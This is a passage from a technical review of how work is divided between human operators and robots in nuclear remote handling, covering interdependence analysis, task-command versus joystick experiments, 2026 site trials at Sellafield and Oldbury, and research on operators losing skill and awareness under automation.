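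In the competition's five hose runs, the operator intervened in half of the 50 scripts. Eight scripts still failed, and the team recovered from all eight. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen. The operator rarely used the control for moving single joints, but the team would have failed three of the five runs without it, so rare use would have been a poor reason to remove it.

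The team won the competition with 52 of 60 points, against 39 for the runner-up. This is weak evidence for the method, since the teams also differed in their software and operators. The hose script is better evidence because the same team changed how far the operator could take part, and could then correct errors that had previously ended an attempt.

### Two steps in the container store

Johnson and colleagues record dependencies in an *interdependence analysis* table. For each thing a step requires, designers rate how well one party can do it and how the other could help, then do the same with the roles reversed. The table below covers two steps, lifting out the inner vessel and weighing it, and gives the ratings in words instead of the original method's colours. It assumes the robot has cameras and a force sensor but no sensor that confirms a secure grip.

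| Requirement | Can the robot do it? | How can the supervisor help? | Can the person do it by teleoperation? | How can the robot help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting: position the gripper | Usually | Correct the position (optional) | Usually, but slowly | Show which positions the arm can reach (optional) |
| Lifting: confirm the grip | No | Judge it from the cameras (required) | Yes, with a good view | Show the gripping force (optional) |
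| Weighing: read the scale | Yes | No help needed | Yes | Record the reading (optional) |
| Weighing: explain an unexpected weight | Sometimes | Look for water or damage (optional) | Usually | Find earlier readings (optional) |

Designers then choose which arrangements to support. Suppose the robot performs both steps with the supervisor's help. It raises the vessel by one centimetre and pauses for the supervisor to check the grip, so that a bad grip drops the vessel only one centimetre. The two parties then need the following:

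| Step and party | Observe | Predict | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting: supervisor | A side view of the gripper and the vessel; the gripping force | The planned path and the pause | Approve the lift, correct the grip or have the robot lower the vessel |
| Lifting: robot | The supervisor's answer | How long an answer should take | Request a check of the grip |
| Weighing: supervisor | The measured and recorded weights; a close view of the vessel | That the vessel will stay on the scale if its weight is unexpected | Order a second weighing or have the robot set the vessel aside |
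| Weighing: robot | Whether the supervisor has accepted the weight | Which differences the supervisor will want to check | Alert the supervisor to an unexpected weight |

In this analysis, the robot cannot do without a person for one requirement, confirming the grip. During an unattended mission, no supervisor is there to help with any of the requirements. Where that help is optional, the site can accept more errors or delays, but it cannot run the mission without help that is required. Before the robot lifts vessels overnight, the site would have to give it a way to confirm the grip, such as contact sensors in the gripper's jaws.

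Johnson and colleagues also ask designers to evaluate the whole system after every change, because a change to one step can affect another. If contact sensors check the grip, the robot no longer needs to pause after one centimetre. But during that pause the supervisor might have noticed water on the vessel, which would have explained an unexpected weight a minute later. Automating the grip check would then make the weighing less reliable.

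Designers still assign the ratings in such a table, so the shortage of performance data affects this method too. If they overrate the new contact sensors, the table will list the supervisor's check as optional when it is required.

### What lists and levels are still good for

Cummings acknowledges the criticism that levels of automation concentrate on dividing work and neglect collaboration, but defends them as a way for engineers to picture and discuss the possible designs. This defence is reasonable early in a project. Even with only two requirements per step, a table like the first one above would need 16 rows and 64 ratings for the full container inspection. A quick comparison of strengths can reduce that work. For example, Johnson's team soon ruled out having the operator help the robot keep its balance because of the half-second delay.

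Another early aid, from Cummings, sorts tasks by the kind of thinking they need and by how uncertain the situation is. Turning an ordinary lid is a practised skill, and setting aside a vessel that is 50 grams too light follows a rule. Working out that water might be hiding a loss of material takes knowledge. Expertise, the next level, comes from using that knowledge in very different conditions. Skills are the best candidates for automation if the sensors are reliable, followed by rules that engineers have tested well. For tasks that need knowledge or expertise, Cummings would have the machine assist a person.

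Cummings wrote in 2014 that computers could not yet do knowledge-based reasoning, and that judgement is now dated. The advice to examine the sensors and the uncertainty has held up better. The drilling robot followed the same program whether or not the researchers had covered the target, but it lacked information when the target was covered.

### Counting the person's share

Designers may want to summarise a division of work in one number. Chen and colleagues use the *subtask allocation ratio*, the share of subtasks that the person performs. If a job has *N* subtasks, and δᵢ is 1 when the person mainly controls subtask *i* and 0 when the robot does, then

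SAR = (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_N) / *N*

A ratio of 1 means the person does everything, and 0 means the robot does. In the main drilling experiment, the operators in the shared arrangement selected the target, brought the drill near it and withdrew the drill afterwards. The robot aligned the drill and made the hole. The person did three of the five subtasks, a ratio of 0.6.

The container inspection has eight steps. If a person opens the container and lifts out the vessel by teleoperation and the robot does the rest, the ratio is 2/8 = 0.25. The ratio is the same if the person instead takes the container from the rack and returns it at the end, but then the person only moves the sealed container and the robot does all the work while it is open. That difference would matter a great deal to a site worried about dropped vessels.

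Chen and colleagues acknowledge that different divisions of work can have the same ratio, and their own results include an example. In a separate series of drilling trials, the operators selected the target, approached it and aligned the drill, while the robot drilled and withdrew. The ratio was again 0.6, but 72% of trials succeeded, compared with 82% in the main experiment, and the average error in the drill's angle was 12.2 degrees, compared with 2.2. The different division may not explain the whole gap, because operators in the main experiment had more freedom to recover from errors.

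The same series shows more directly that the choice of subtask matters. The researchers started with the fully automatic robot and gave the person one more subtask at a time, so the ratio rose by 0.2 at each step:

| Subtask newly given to the person | Ratio | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 96% |
| Selecting the target | 0.2 | 92% |
| Approaching it | 0.4 | 88% |
| Aligning the drill | 0.6 | 72% |
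| Drilling | 0.8 | 58% |
| Withdrawing the drill | 1.0 | 53% |

Performance fell by four percentage points when the person handled the approach and by 16 when the person handled the alignment. The operators were novices working in good conditions, and the order might well be different if the target were partly hidden.

The ratio also depends on how finely designers divide the job. Elsewhere in the same study, Chen and colleagues describe shared drilling as three subtasks: the person brings the drill near the target, then the robot aligns it and drills. The ratio is then 0.33 instead of 0.6, although the robot's part is the same.

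For shared control, the researchers define a continuous version of the ratio, which replaces the ones and zeros with the person's average weight in controlling each subtask. If the person and the container robot have equal weight while opening the container and lifting the vessel, and the robot does everything else, the ratio is (0.5 + 0.5)/8 = 0.125. The ratio is the same if the person performs one subtask entirely by hand and leaves the other seven to the robot. Each subtask counts equally, so a ten-second grip affects the ratio as much as a five-minute leak test.

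In the container store, the robot performs all eight steps under both supervised autonomy and mission-based automation, so the ratio of the person's subtasks to all subtasks is 0 in both cases. If designers also count choosing each step as a subtask, the total becomes 16, and a supervisor who chooses each step as the work proceeds does 8 of them, a ratio of 0.5. The ratio is the same for a supervisor who chooses all eight steps the evening before and goes home, because neither count includes watching the robot.

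## Does commanding tasks work better than driving the robot by hand?

People usually finish a remote handling job sooner when they give the robot tasks than when they move it themselves, and they find the work less demanding. Results from two decades of experiments are fairly consistent on this, but much less so on whether the robot also makes fewer mistakes, which matters more than speed at a site that handles radioactive vessels.

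### Stacking cubes by gamepad or by mouse click

Marturi, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Advanced Robotic Manipulations for Nuclear Decommissioning*, describe a 2016 pilot study based on two common jobs in nuclear waste handling. Ten people who had never used the equipment controlled an industrial arm with a gamepad while watching it on camera displays. The first task was to push three buttons in a fixed order. They succeeded in 95% of attempts in quiet conditions and 87% with recorded factory noise. The quiet attempts always came first, so practice should have made the noisy ones easier, and the noise may have lowered the success rate by more than eight percentage points.

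The participants then stacked three wooden cubes, each 4 centimetres wide, with the noise playing. Their success rate fell to 74%. Many had trouble combining the camera views and drove the arm into its surroundings. They also rated the demands of each task from 0 to 100 on a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index. Mental demand averaged 71.5 for stacking and 57.5 for pushing buttons.

In the semi-autonomous version, the operator marked a cube in the camera picture with mouse clicks. The software tracked the cube and guided the gripper to a point above it. The robot then gripped the cube, placed it on the stack and returned to its starting position to wait for the next command. Stacking all three cubes took 49.3 seconds on average, which was faster than the novices. The robot never hit anything, but 2 of its 10 runs failed because the software did not track a cube correctly.

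The semi-autonomous system succeeded in 80% of 10 runs, and the novices in 74% of 30. With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance. Marturi and colleagues also conclude that autonomous methods can reduce the operator's workload. Their workload ratings show that stacking by teleoperation was demanding, but they collected no ratings for supervising the robot.

The robot's task was also easier than it would be in a real waste cell. The software already had the size of the cubes and the locations for stacking them, and the researchers kept the lighting steady.

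### Who should drive?

Researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory had already run larger experiments with wheeled robots. In *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (2005), Bruemmer, Few and colleagues compared two of their robot's modes. In "safe" mode, a person drove with a joystick, and the robot slowed and stopped to avoid obstacles. In "shared" mode, the robot found its own way and the person could redirect it.

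The mode names are misleading. "Safe" mode is teleoperation with automatic collision prevention, and "shared" mode is closer to supervised autonomy than to shared control, because the person and the robot take turns steering. The robot prevented collisions in both modes, so the comparison shows what its navigation added.

In the first experiment, 107 visitors to a science exposition each had 60 seconds to find five objects in an arena they could not see directly. They were aged 3 to 78, with an average age of 14. Those who let the robot drive found 2.87 objects on average, and those who drove it themselves found 2.35.

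One possible explanation was that a lone operator had too much to do. In a later experiment, the researchers therefore divided the work among teams of six, with two people driving, two operating the camera and two reading a map that showed where three mannequins stood. The 20 teams still reached all three mannequins faster when the robot drove, taking 466.8 seconds on average, compared with 641.1 when people drove. The drivers also moved the joystick less, which the researchers used as an indirect measure of workload.

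The joystick vibrated whenever a driver kept pushing towards an obstacle, and the researchers counted each vibration as an error. There were 16.8 errors per run when the robot drove and 25.1 when people drove. The rates per minute were close, at about 2.2 and 2.3, so the robot's runs had fewer errors almost entirely because they were shorter.

A better display can also reduce errors without changing how the person and robot share control. In another of the Idaho experiments, 64 museum visitors drove in "safe" mode for three minutes, half with live video and half with a three-dimensional map that the robot built as it moved. The two groups explored about the same share of the arena, but the map group averaged 11.0 errors, 23% fewer than the video group's 14.3. The whole map interface used 64,000 bits per second, compared with 3 million for the video alone.

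The researchers also learned that a robot should not take over without warning. In an earlier version of "shared" mode, the robot automatically tried to free itself whenever it got stuck, and some confused drivers fought it for control. The researchers changed the software so that the robot needed the driver's permission first, which moved this one action down to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

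### Swabbing a surface from another country

Nuclear workers swab surfaces to check for contamination. The tool has to follow a path while pressing with a steady force, which is difficult with a joystick. In *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (García Cárdenas, Kenan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people in Bristol did this task with a robot arm in Genoa. Sending a command and receiving feedback took less than 100 milliseconds in total.

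Each participant used a joystick, a touchscreen and a one-click mode in which the robot followed a stored path under supervision. On the touchscreen, participants moved a finger over the live camera picture and the tool followed. A controller in Genoa regulated the pressure, so the delay did not affect it. This is shared control, because the person steers the tool along the surface while the robot controls how hard it presses.

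| | Joystick | Touchscreen | One click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 5.38 minutes | 2.50 minutes | Not compared |
| Coverage of a wavy path | 84.1% | 90.7% | Not compared |
| Workload (0–100) | 52 | 43 | 31 |

Workload was lowest with one click, 21 points below the joystick. The touchscreen lowered workload by 9 points compared with the joystick, even though participants were still steering. A site that compares a new autonomous robot with its old joysticks could therefore credit autonomy with an improvement that better controls would have brought anyway.

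García Cárdenas and colleagues included the one-click mode to find out how low the workload could get, and left it out of their comparison of times. They do not present it as an alternative for real work. A stored path is useful only if everything about the task is known and nothing moves, whereas people decontaminating a real surface have to make decisions as they go. Most participants had experience with robots and game controllers, but none were professional operators.

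### Fast with rocks, less exact with small targets

*Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* is the clearest recent comparison of direct control and task commands. Sixteen people aged 21 to 29 collected rocks with a simulated arm on a virtual Moon. In one mode, they moved the arm with a joystick. In the other, they looked at a rock, checked that the software had highlighted the right one and pressed a button to confirm, so the robot didn't reach for everything they looked at. The robot then picked up the rock and waited for them to choose a place for it in the same way.

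Each participant placed rocks on a 30-centimetre-wide platform in some trials and inside a 10-centimetre square on it in others. The rocks were 5 to 10 centimetres across, so the square left little room for error.

| | Joystick | Task command |
|---|---|---|
| Time per rock | 47.65 s | 18.43 s |
| Time to pick it up | 27.8 s | 6.6 s |
| Time to place it | 19.9 s | 11.8 s |
| Workload (0–100) | 32.54 | 18.26 |
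| Average error, large target | 7.50 cm | 6.29 cm |
| Average error, small target | 2.43 cm | 4.12 cm |
| Successes, large target | 144 of 144 | 144 of 144 |
| Successes, small target | 135 of 144 | 126 of 144 |

Most of the time saved was in picking up the rocks. With a joystick, participants had to line up the gripper by repeatedly comparing its position with the rock's. In the other mode, the simulator gave the robot the rock's exact position. A real robot would have to estimate that position from camera images, and tracking can fail, as it did in Marturi and colleagues' pilot study.

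In some trials, participants also had to respond to spoken alerts, for example by pressing one button for low oxygen and another for high temperature. With the large target, these alerts slowed joystick users by 20.2% on average and task-command users by 7.1%. With the small target, the gap almost disappeared (2.7% against 1.2%). Participants answered the alerts about equally well in both modes. Such slowdowns matter for any supervisor who also has to listen to colleagues or watch the rest of a plant.

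The joystick was better for precise placement. Its users could see and correct errors until they released the rock. After a task command, the robot went to the point the participant had been looking at and released the rock 5 centimetres above the surface, without further correction. Eye tracking has limited accuracy, and the movement may have added to the error. The researchers suggest letting the operator take over for the final adjustment, or having the robot correct its position with cameras and force sensors.

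Whether the extra failures are worth the saved time depends on what a failure costs. With the small target, the reported averages work out at about 52.0 seconds per rock with the joystick and 19.4 with task commands. If every failed placement costs a further *C* seconds, the expected times are

joystick: 52.0 + 0.0625*C*  
task command: 19.4 + 0.125*C*

Task commands and the joystick break even when *C* is about 520 seconds, or nearly nine minutes. Task commands are much faster overall if someone can pick up a misplaced rock and try again in a minute, but the joystick is the better choice if a badly placed vessel stops work in the container store for a day. The exact break-even point is uncertain because it is based on only 9 additional failures in 144 attempts, but a day is far above any plausible value for it.

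Automatic help can also make completion times more predictable. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), people with paralysis controlled a household robot through muscle signals. For a task with a cup, the standard deviation of their completion times was 2.3 times higher under pure teleoperation than when the robot aligned itself automatically. The time saved varied between tasks and was greatest when the robot had to travel through several rooms. A home is not a hazardous site, but predictable times would also help a nuclear plant schedule work in a shared cell.

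### Commanding robots from orbit

In the Surface Avatar experiments, astronauts on the International Space Station commanded robots in an imitation Martian landscape in Oberpfaffenhofen, Germany. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) led the project with the European Space Agency (ESA). Bauer, Köpken and colleagues (2025), in *System Architecture and Design Considerations for the Humanoid Robot Rollin’ Justin*, describe how the astronauts gave a robot a task:

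1. The astronaut's screen shows the view from the robot's camera. Blue overlays mark the objects the robot knows about, at the positions where its software estimates them to be.
2. The astronaut selects one of these objects.
3. The interface lists the actions that the robot can perform with that object.
4. The astronaut chooses an action.
5. The robot carries it out autonomously. The astronaut can follow its progress through the camera, on a map and on a three-dimensional model of the robot's posture.

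The overlays let the astronaut check the robot's information before giving a command. If an overlay lies next to a sample tube instead of on it, the software has the position wrong, and the robot would probably miss the tube. In the container store, a supervisor could use the same kind of display to notice that the software had mistaken container 15 for container 14. This is an example of the observability that Johnson and colleagues ask for. The check works only if the camera shows the object clearly and the supervisor looks before clicking.

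The list of actions also saves the astronaut from remembering what each robot can do. But the astronaut can't use it to order an action the engineers did not provide, or to handle an object the robot does not recognise. In those cases, the astronaut could switch to direct control and use a joystick to move the robot's base or head, or a hand-held device that moved its arm and reproduced the forces on its hand.

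Signals took about 800 milliseconds to travel to the robot and back. An arm moving at 10 centimetres per second travels 8 centimetres in that time, so an astronaut controlling it directly has to allow for the delay in every correction. With a task command, the robot makes the corrections itself, and the delay matters mainly at the start and end of the task. Force feedback with this much delay can make an arm unstable, so the engineers needed a special control method to prevent this.

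The first session, in 2022, used only Rollin' Justin, a humanoid robot on wheels. In the final session, on 24 July 2025, NASA astronaut Jonny Kim commanded four robots. DLR's *Marching towards Mars* (2025) and ESA's *Human minds, robotic hands* describe what was new. ESA's four-legged robot Spot searched for sample containers on its own and carried them to a handover station. When it failed to grip one, it detected the failure, tried again and succeeded. Meanwhile, Kim could work with Justin, which took the containers from the station to a lander.

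The team also jammed one leg of Bert, a smaller four-legged robot, to give Kim an unexpected problem. Kim had Bert try different ways of walking and rated them until it found one that worked on three legs. During preparation, an AI chatbot had answered Kim's questions about the robots and their controls. Kim completed every task, including the optional ones, within two and a half hours.

Kim still took direct control several times. After Bert had learned to walk on three legs, Kim steered it through a cave with the joystick, using the robot's camera. Kim also manually controlled a rover to pick up a sample container and put it in the handover station. DLR writes that Justin and Spot collected the samples autonomously, but ESA writes that Kim guided Justin with a mixture of direct control and pre-set commands. ESA's account is more specific and probably closer to what happened.

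An explorer is likely to use direct control in a cave, not yet knowing which objects will be there to select. But the rover's container was a familiar object, so unfamiliarity can't explain every choice of direct control. Surface Avatar shows that one person can combine both methods across several robots despite the delay. It does not measure how much faster or safer the combination is, because no one did the same tasks by direct control alone.

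### An emergency exercise without automation

Emergency workers may not know where objects are. The robots of Germany's nuclear emergency service, Kerntechnische Hilfsdienst (KHG), had no autonomous functions. For *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response*, researchers trained as operators and took part in a five-day KHG exercise.

In the main mission, the operator drove a tracked robot to a mock-up of a contaminated room and hooked a wire loop on the robot's arm over the door handle. To open the door, the operator had to control the arm while reversing the robot. Inside, the robot had to find an object the size of an AA battery, take the lid off a shielded container and put the object in. It then had to leave and close the door.

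Three trainees attempted the mission and took about 65 minutes on average. Two of them needed guidance to get the robot out safely from a team member standing near it, where nobody could stand in a real accident with high radiation.

The researchers concluded that the demands on the operator's attention were the main cause of poor performance. Interpreting the camera pictures and controlling the arm at the same time made both harder, and operators made more unnecessary movements as they tired. A command such as "open the door" could replace much of the manual control, but the operator would still have to judge whether the door was clear.

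This conclusion comes from the researchers' own experience, notes and informal conversations. They did not compare the robot with a more automated one, and experienced KHG operators would presumably have needed less help. Still, the exercise involved things that laboratory experiments usually leave out, such as a door, a ramp, poor light and more than an hour of continuous concentration.

KHG also keeps its robots simple because it wants them to work reliably at any hour and be easy to learn. Emergency services are wary of new functions that nobody has tested thoroughly. The researchers therefore recommend introducing autonomy gradually through variable autonomy, with a person still able to take control.

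### What nuclear sites use in 2026

Nuclear operators are now testing much better remote controls and preparing to automate some work. Their announcements often describe trials and regular use in similar language, so it helps to separate the two.

| Site and job | Who controls the movements? | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sellafield: taking swabs with a four-legged robot | An operator, through hand movements | Trial with simulated contamination |
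| Sellafield: inspection with four-legged robots | Operators can control the robots remotely | Deployed in active areas; moving towards routine use |
| Oldbury: handling debris from old fuel | An operator, through hand movements with force feedback | Trial |
| Oldbury: sorting mixed radioactive waste | Automatic system | In development; testing planned from about mid-2027 |

At Sellafield, a large nuclear site in north-west England, workers take hundreds of swabs a day by hand in contaminated areas. Sellafield Ltd's *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield*, published in February 2026, describes the site's first attempt to take swabs with a Spot robot. An operator moved a hand-held controller that gave some sense of touch, and software turned the movements into commands for Spot's arm. The robot went into a restricted area containing radioactive material, but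 blue chalk stood in for contamination on the surface.

Spot brought back a sample of the chalk, which showed that the tool could pick up material. One successful swab is little evidence of whether a robot can take over hundreds of swabs a day, or of how its samples would compare with a worker's. The method also relies on direct control. A possible next step, based on García Cárdenas and colleagues' touchscreen, is for the operator to steer while the robot regulates the pressure.

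Inspection is further along. According to Sellafield Ltd's *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?*, the company tried out a four-legged robot for three days in 2021 and first sent one into a highly radioactive area in 2023–24, where it followed routine inspection routes and took pictures and radiation readings. In 2025 an operator controlled a robot from outside the site boundary for the first time. The robots have done real work, but the company is still planning to make them part of normal operations. Inspection is also easier to hand over than manipulation, because a robot taking pictures isn't holding anything it could drop.

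Robot arms have reached some active areas too. World Nuclear News' *Robotic arm retrofitted to old glovebox at Sellafield* reports that engineers fitted an arm to an old glovebox and operated it there, a first for an active nuclear glovebox. This is still only a demonstration, since Sellafield has hundreds of redundant gloveboxes. World Nuclear News' *Simulator aids upgrade of Sellafield robots* describes how engineers elsewhere on the site are testing robot programs in a detailed virtual copy of a waste-handling facility. They can find a bad movement before the real arm makes it, provided that the copy matches the facility.

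Workers at Oldbury, a former nuclear power station in south-west England, need to retrieve and sort fuel element debris, the material that once held the nuclear fuel. Tomorrow's World Today reports that they currently wear full protective clothing and reach over thick walls with manual gripping tools. Government Technology's *Robotics trialled to tackle nuclear waste* describes a trial of remotely operated arms for this job. The arms copy the operator's hand movements, and the operator feels resistance when the gripper closes on an object. The work is safer and less strenuous, but the operator still makes every movement.

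The second Oldbury project, Auto-SAS, is meant to identify and sort mixed waste automatically using sensors and 3D scanning. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which is responsible for cleaning up these sites, has committed up to £9.5 million over four years and says the system will be the first of its kind on a nuclear site. In World Nuclear News' *UK looks to robots to assist in waste management tasks*, the authority calls the project a "stepping-stone" to the routine use of autonomous systems and continuous operations.

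Waste sorting is repetitive, but the objects are much less predictable than those in the experiments. The software in the 2016 pilot study had the exact size of three identical cubes, and the lunar simulator gave the robot the position of every rock. Marturi and colleagues note that many old waste containers have unknown contents because early records were poor. Auto-SAS will have to recognise objects that nobody has listed, and putting highly radioactive waste in a container meant for less dangerous material would be much more serious than losing nine minutes.

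## What does the supervisor lose as the robot does more?

In the experiments that favoured task commands over joysticks, the robots' failures were mostly small, such as the software losing track of a cube or the arm releasing a rock a few centimetres off target. At a nuclear site, the supervisor also has to handle worse failures. If the robot stops with a vessel hanging from its gripper, the supervisor has to work out what happened and finish the lift under manual control, perhaps after weeks of the robot doing all the lifting. The *out-of-the-loop problem* is the difficulty of noticing a fault and taking over after a period without active control. People often miss the fault, and even a supervisor who notices it at once may no longer be able to deal with it.

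### Fewer interventions, less practice

The classic account of this problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which concerns industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. When designers follow the leftover principle and automate all they can, operators have to watch the automation and take over when something goes wrong. People learn to do both by controlling the process themselves, which they no longer do once it is automated. Bainbridge calls this a paradox because the operator gets a task that only someone already in control could do.

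The most obvious loss is manual skill. Experienced operators bring a plant to a new output level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced operators make the output swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of when and how far to move a control, so an expert who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a beginner. Such an operator has to wait for the result of each action and can't easily tell whether a strange result comes from a plant fault or a misjudged action. But people usually take over because something is wrong, which takes more skill than normal running.

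Supervisors at the container store would have the same difficulty. A supervisor who takes over the gripper and sees it miss the lid won't know whether the arm is out of alignment or they moved the joystick too far. If a lid jams every twelve or thirteen nights and five supervisors take turns, each of them frees one about every two months, whereas an operator who opened every lid by teleoperation would handle 40 in one shift.

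Supervisors also lose knowledge. To work out a response to an unfamiliar fault, an operator must know how the process behaves. People find this knowledge harder to recall if they rarely use it, and they develop it by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge doubts that classroom teaching without practical exercises can replace that experience. Bainbridge also reports a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of people who had run them by hand, which later generations would not have. Nuclear sites now introducing robots could be in the same position. Their first supervisors may well be experienced teleoperators, and the loss might not show until those people retire.

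Someone taking over also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. In the container store, the robot inspects one or two containers in that time. A supervisor who has to act at once can't spend that long catching up and has to decide with very little information.

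Bainbridge argues that a site does not solve the problem by giving up manual takeover and asking the supervisor only to check the robot's decisions. If a computer makes the decisions because it is faster and takes more into account than a person can, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, so the supervisor can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable. In the container store, a person could judge whether it was sensible to set a vessel aside, but could not verify each small correction of the gripping force.

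The supervisor's job can also be unpleasant, because it is boring and carries a lot of responsibility. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present, which gave them some practice at manual control.

### Taking over from a robot that inspects plutonium

Bainbridge's argument draws on earlier studies of process operators and pilots. In 2000, Kaber, Onal and Endsley published an experiment that tested part of that argument on a job much like the one in the container store. Ten students worked at five levels of automation with a simulated robot that inspected containers of plutonium. In each trial at the four higher levels, the automation failed twice and the student had to continue by hand.

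As the level of automation rose, routine performance improved somewhat and the students reported less workload, but their *situation awareness* (perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next) got worse. Their manual performance after a failure also tended to be worse at higher levels. The result for speed is less certain, because one sentence about completion times contradicts the paper's reported trend.

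A message announced each failure, so the students did not have to detect anything, and the experiment measured how well they recovered once they knew the automation had stopped. Even an immediate and unmistakable alarm did not remove the disadvantage, which strengthens the result. But the students met two failures in every automated trial, so they would have expected the next one. A supervisor who has seen the robot work for two months without a fault might recover less well than they did.

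In an earlier experiment, published in 1995, Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task with decision software to support them. People who had relied more on the software had poorer situation awareness and did worse when they had to manage without it. Endsley and Kiris thought intermediate levels of automation were best because these kept people involved while still helping them. If that were generally true, a designer could look for a level that brought most of the benefit with little of the harm.

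### Eighteen experiments together

Experiments with ten students can't establish a general rule. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise a larger analysis that some of them published in 2014. It combined 18 experiments, including the two above, that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree was higher if the machine did more at the same stage of the work or also took over a later one. The four stages, described earlier, were acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting.

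The group calls the expected pattern the *lumberjack effect*. More automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but worsens performance when the automation fails. The name comes from the idea that a taller tree falls harder. In Wickens (2021), *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, the standing tree represents automation working correctly.

Few of the original publications reported the size of their effects, so the analysts compared rankings. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, and calculated a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. Without ties, it is

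τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

where *C* is the number of pairs of conditions that come in the same order in both rankings, and *D* is the number that come in the opposite order. Five levels of automation give ten pairs. If situation awareness is worse at the higher level in eight pairs and better in two, τ is (2 − 8)/10 = −0.6. The analysts treated two results as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant, and used a form of tau that allows for ties.

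The table gives the averages and three of the experiments. Li, Wickens and colleagues studied people controlling a simulated robot arm during routine work and when something unusual happened.

| | Routine performance | Manual performance after a failure | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all experiments with data | +0.51 | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| Kaber, Onal and Endsley | +0.32 | −0.41 | −0.78 | −0.63 |
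| Endsley and Kiris | No value | −0.84 | 0 | −0.84 |
| Li and colleagues | +1 | No value | −1 | −1 |

All four averages are in the expected direction, but the one for workload is not statistically significant. The individual experiments had very different results. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five of the eleven experiments that measured it, did not change in four and rose in two. In one of those two, Endsley and Kaber's test of their own ten levels, workload rose as well. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured manual performance after a failure, and it got worse in five of them.

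Tau reflects only the order of the results. It would be −1 whether each added degree of automation slowed recovery by one second or by ten minutes. A plant manager can conclude from these figures that recovery tends to get worse, but can't calculate how much time to allow for it.

The size of the loss matters because a loss during rare failures can be small compared with the routine gain. Suppose a higher level of automation saves two minutes per container, and the supervisor has to take over once in 500 containers. The higher level then saves 1,000 minutes between takeovers, so it takes more time overall only if it makes each recovery nearly 17 hours longer. However, time is a poor measure if an out-of-practice supervisor is more likely to drop a container.

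### From analysing to choosing

The analysts then looked at six experiments in which the automation went from helping people understand a situation to helping them choose an action. In the container store, this is the difference between software that reports a vessel as 50 grams too light and software that also recommends setting the vessel aside.

The trade-off was stronger in these six experiments. Automation had an average correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with manual performance after a failure. The analysts concluded that people are much more vulnerable to a failure once the automation chooses for them. They attribute this to people remembering things better when they have produced them themselves, so someone who keeps choosing actions also understands the situation better. They recommend that people keep some part in both the decisions and the actions if taking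 over by hand is a serious concern.

This is the most useful design advice from the analysis, but the evidence for it is weak. Only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is the average of two values. The analysts also looked for this boundary after seeing the overall results, which makes it more likely that the pattern is due to chance.

They found no safe middle level of automation, contrary to Endsley and Kiris's advice. Each increase seemed to add some risk. They also found no evidence that experience, the number of other tasks or display design changed the trade-off, though with so few experiments they could easily have missed such an effect. None of the experiments had trained people by having them experience a failure beforehand.

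For the container store, the advice is to prefer a supervisor who chooses the next step to one who clicks to approve the software's choice. Both give one command per step, but the one who chooses has to know which container is open, what the scale showed and what should follow. The other can approve a step without knowing any of this, and would then have to find it out when the robot stopped.

### Do the results apply to professionals?

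Kaber, who helped design several of these experiments, expressed doubts about the research in a 2018 position paper, which Jamieson and Skraaning report and answer in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Kaber accepted that experiments on levels of automation had given conflicting results, and that models of how an individual processes information might not describe operators of complex systems. Kaber argued that researchers should study more realistic work and also consider factors such as teamwork and trust. But Kaber wanted to keep the levels and define them in finer detail, because they were convenient and designers had nothing better.

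Jamieson and Skraaning agree with the criticisms but reject more detailed levels as the remedy. They suspect the concept itself is at fault, so they see no reason why more detail would predict human performance better. They do not think the lack of a replacement is a reason to keep the concept. They also question how useful it is in practice. Several airlines defined rigid levels of cockpit automation for their pilots but later dropped them, because pilots combine functions such as the autopilot and automatic throttle in ways that do not fit a single ranking. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

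Wickens (2017) responds more mildly to Kaber in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*. He argues that simplifying the trade-off model in some respects and elaborating it in others can address some of the concerns about using it in design.

Jamieson and Skraaning's more damaging criticism is that only four of the 18 experiments used people other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. With more automation, routine performance improved among airline pilots, got worse among the military personnel and did not change in the other two experiments. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured manual performance after a failure, and it found no effect. This is too little evidence to say with confidence whether the students' results apply to professionals.

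Jamieson and Skraaning's scepticism came from two decades of work with realistic simulators. Their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, list seven studies between 1997 and 2004 on subjects including trust, automated procedures and teamwork. Most took place in the simulator laboratory of the Halden Reactor Project, an international nuclear research programme in Norway.

### A stuck valve in a nuclear simulator

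Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with licensed nuclear operators. Eight crews worked in a full control room simulator, where a computer system helped them through the procedures for testing the plant's pressure relief valves. Each crew worked once without automation and once at each of three degrees of automation.

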